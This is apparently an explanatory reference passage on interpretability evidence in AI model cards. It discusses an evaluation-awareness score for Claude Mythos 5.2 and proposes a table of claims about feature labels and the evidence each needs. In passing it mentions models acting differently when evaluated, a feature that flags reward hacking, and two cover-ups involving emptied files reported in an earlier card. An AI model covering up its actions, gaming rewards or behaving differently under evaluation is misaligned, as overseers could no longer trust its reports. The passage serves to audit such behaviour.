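Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its card reports a score for evaluation awareness, which cheema (2026) describes in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a specific choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

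The 43% is a different kind of measurement from the 7.6% and 29% for Mythos Preview, so the figures don't show a rise since April. The new score's label also includes a causal claim, because the judge reads descriptions of the activations and decides whether awareness shaped a choice. A judge can find a plausible connection in a transcript even where the model would have made the same choice without that awareness. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The score is no substitute for such an estimate, which steering or more realistic scenarios could provide.

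### Five claims and the evidence each needs

The table below is this reference's own proposal, and no company or regulator has adopted it. It separates five claims that people make with feature labels. The last column shows what evidence the Mythos Preview card gives for each.

| Claim | Evidence needed | In the Mythos Preview card |
|---|---|---|
| A person should look at this transcript | The share of flagged transcripts that reviewers find worth reading, compared with a random sample | Reviewers read the most worrying groups, but the card gives no rate |
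| This feature responds to X | Precision and recall on agent transcripts, using all levels of activation, and a comparison with rival labels | The passages with the strongest activations |
| The model represents X here | A tested label, matched transcripts that differ only in X, and a second method that could have disagreed | Features and verbalizer on the same episodes, often in agreement |
| X drives the behaviour | Many runs with the component switched off in the same version of the model, controls of equal size, and a result that rival labels don't predict | Steering, with control directions for evaluation awareness |
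| X is absent | High recall on known cases of X in the same setting, a check with other SAEs or methods, and a stated limit on what could have been missed | No concerning feature active during the search |

A feature can be a useful flag even if its label is wrong. If the feature labelled "feeling bored" reliably detects reward hacking, a team can use it without knowing why it works. Its success as a flag therefore doesn't support any of the other claims.

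Proving one of these claims also doesn't necessarily prove the others. Even proof that a feature drives a behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour is absent when the feature is inactive. A feature can also detect a behaviour well without causing it. The "unsafe and risky code" feature may be excellent at finding risky behaviour, but raising its activation made the model refuse.

Researchers who claim that the model represents something should check the claim with a second method that is as independent of the first as possible. The verbalizer and the SAE both work from the model's activations, and a subject that runs through the whole transcript can distort the results of both. Facts from outside the transcript provide a better check. If researchers planted a false belief in the model, for instance, they can check whether the label changes when the belief does.

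Companies may not be able to run all these tests on dozens of labels before every release, but they only need to test the labels that a conclusion depends on. They can identify these by crossing out each label and seeing what remains of the conclusion. Without any labels, the two cover-ups in the Mythos Preview card are still cover-ups, but the worry about guilt over the emptied files mostly disappears, so "guilt and shame" is a label that Anthropic would need to test.
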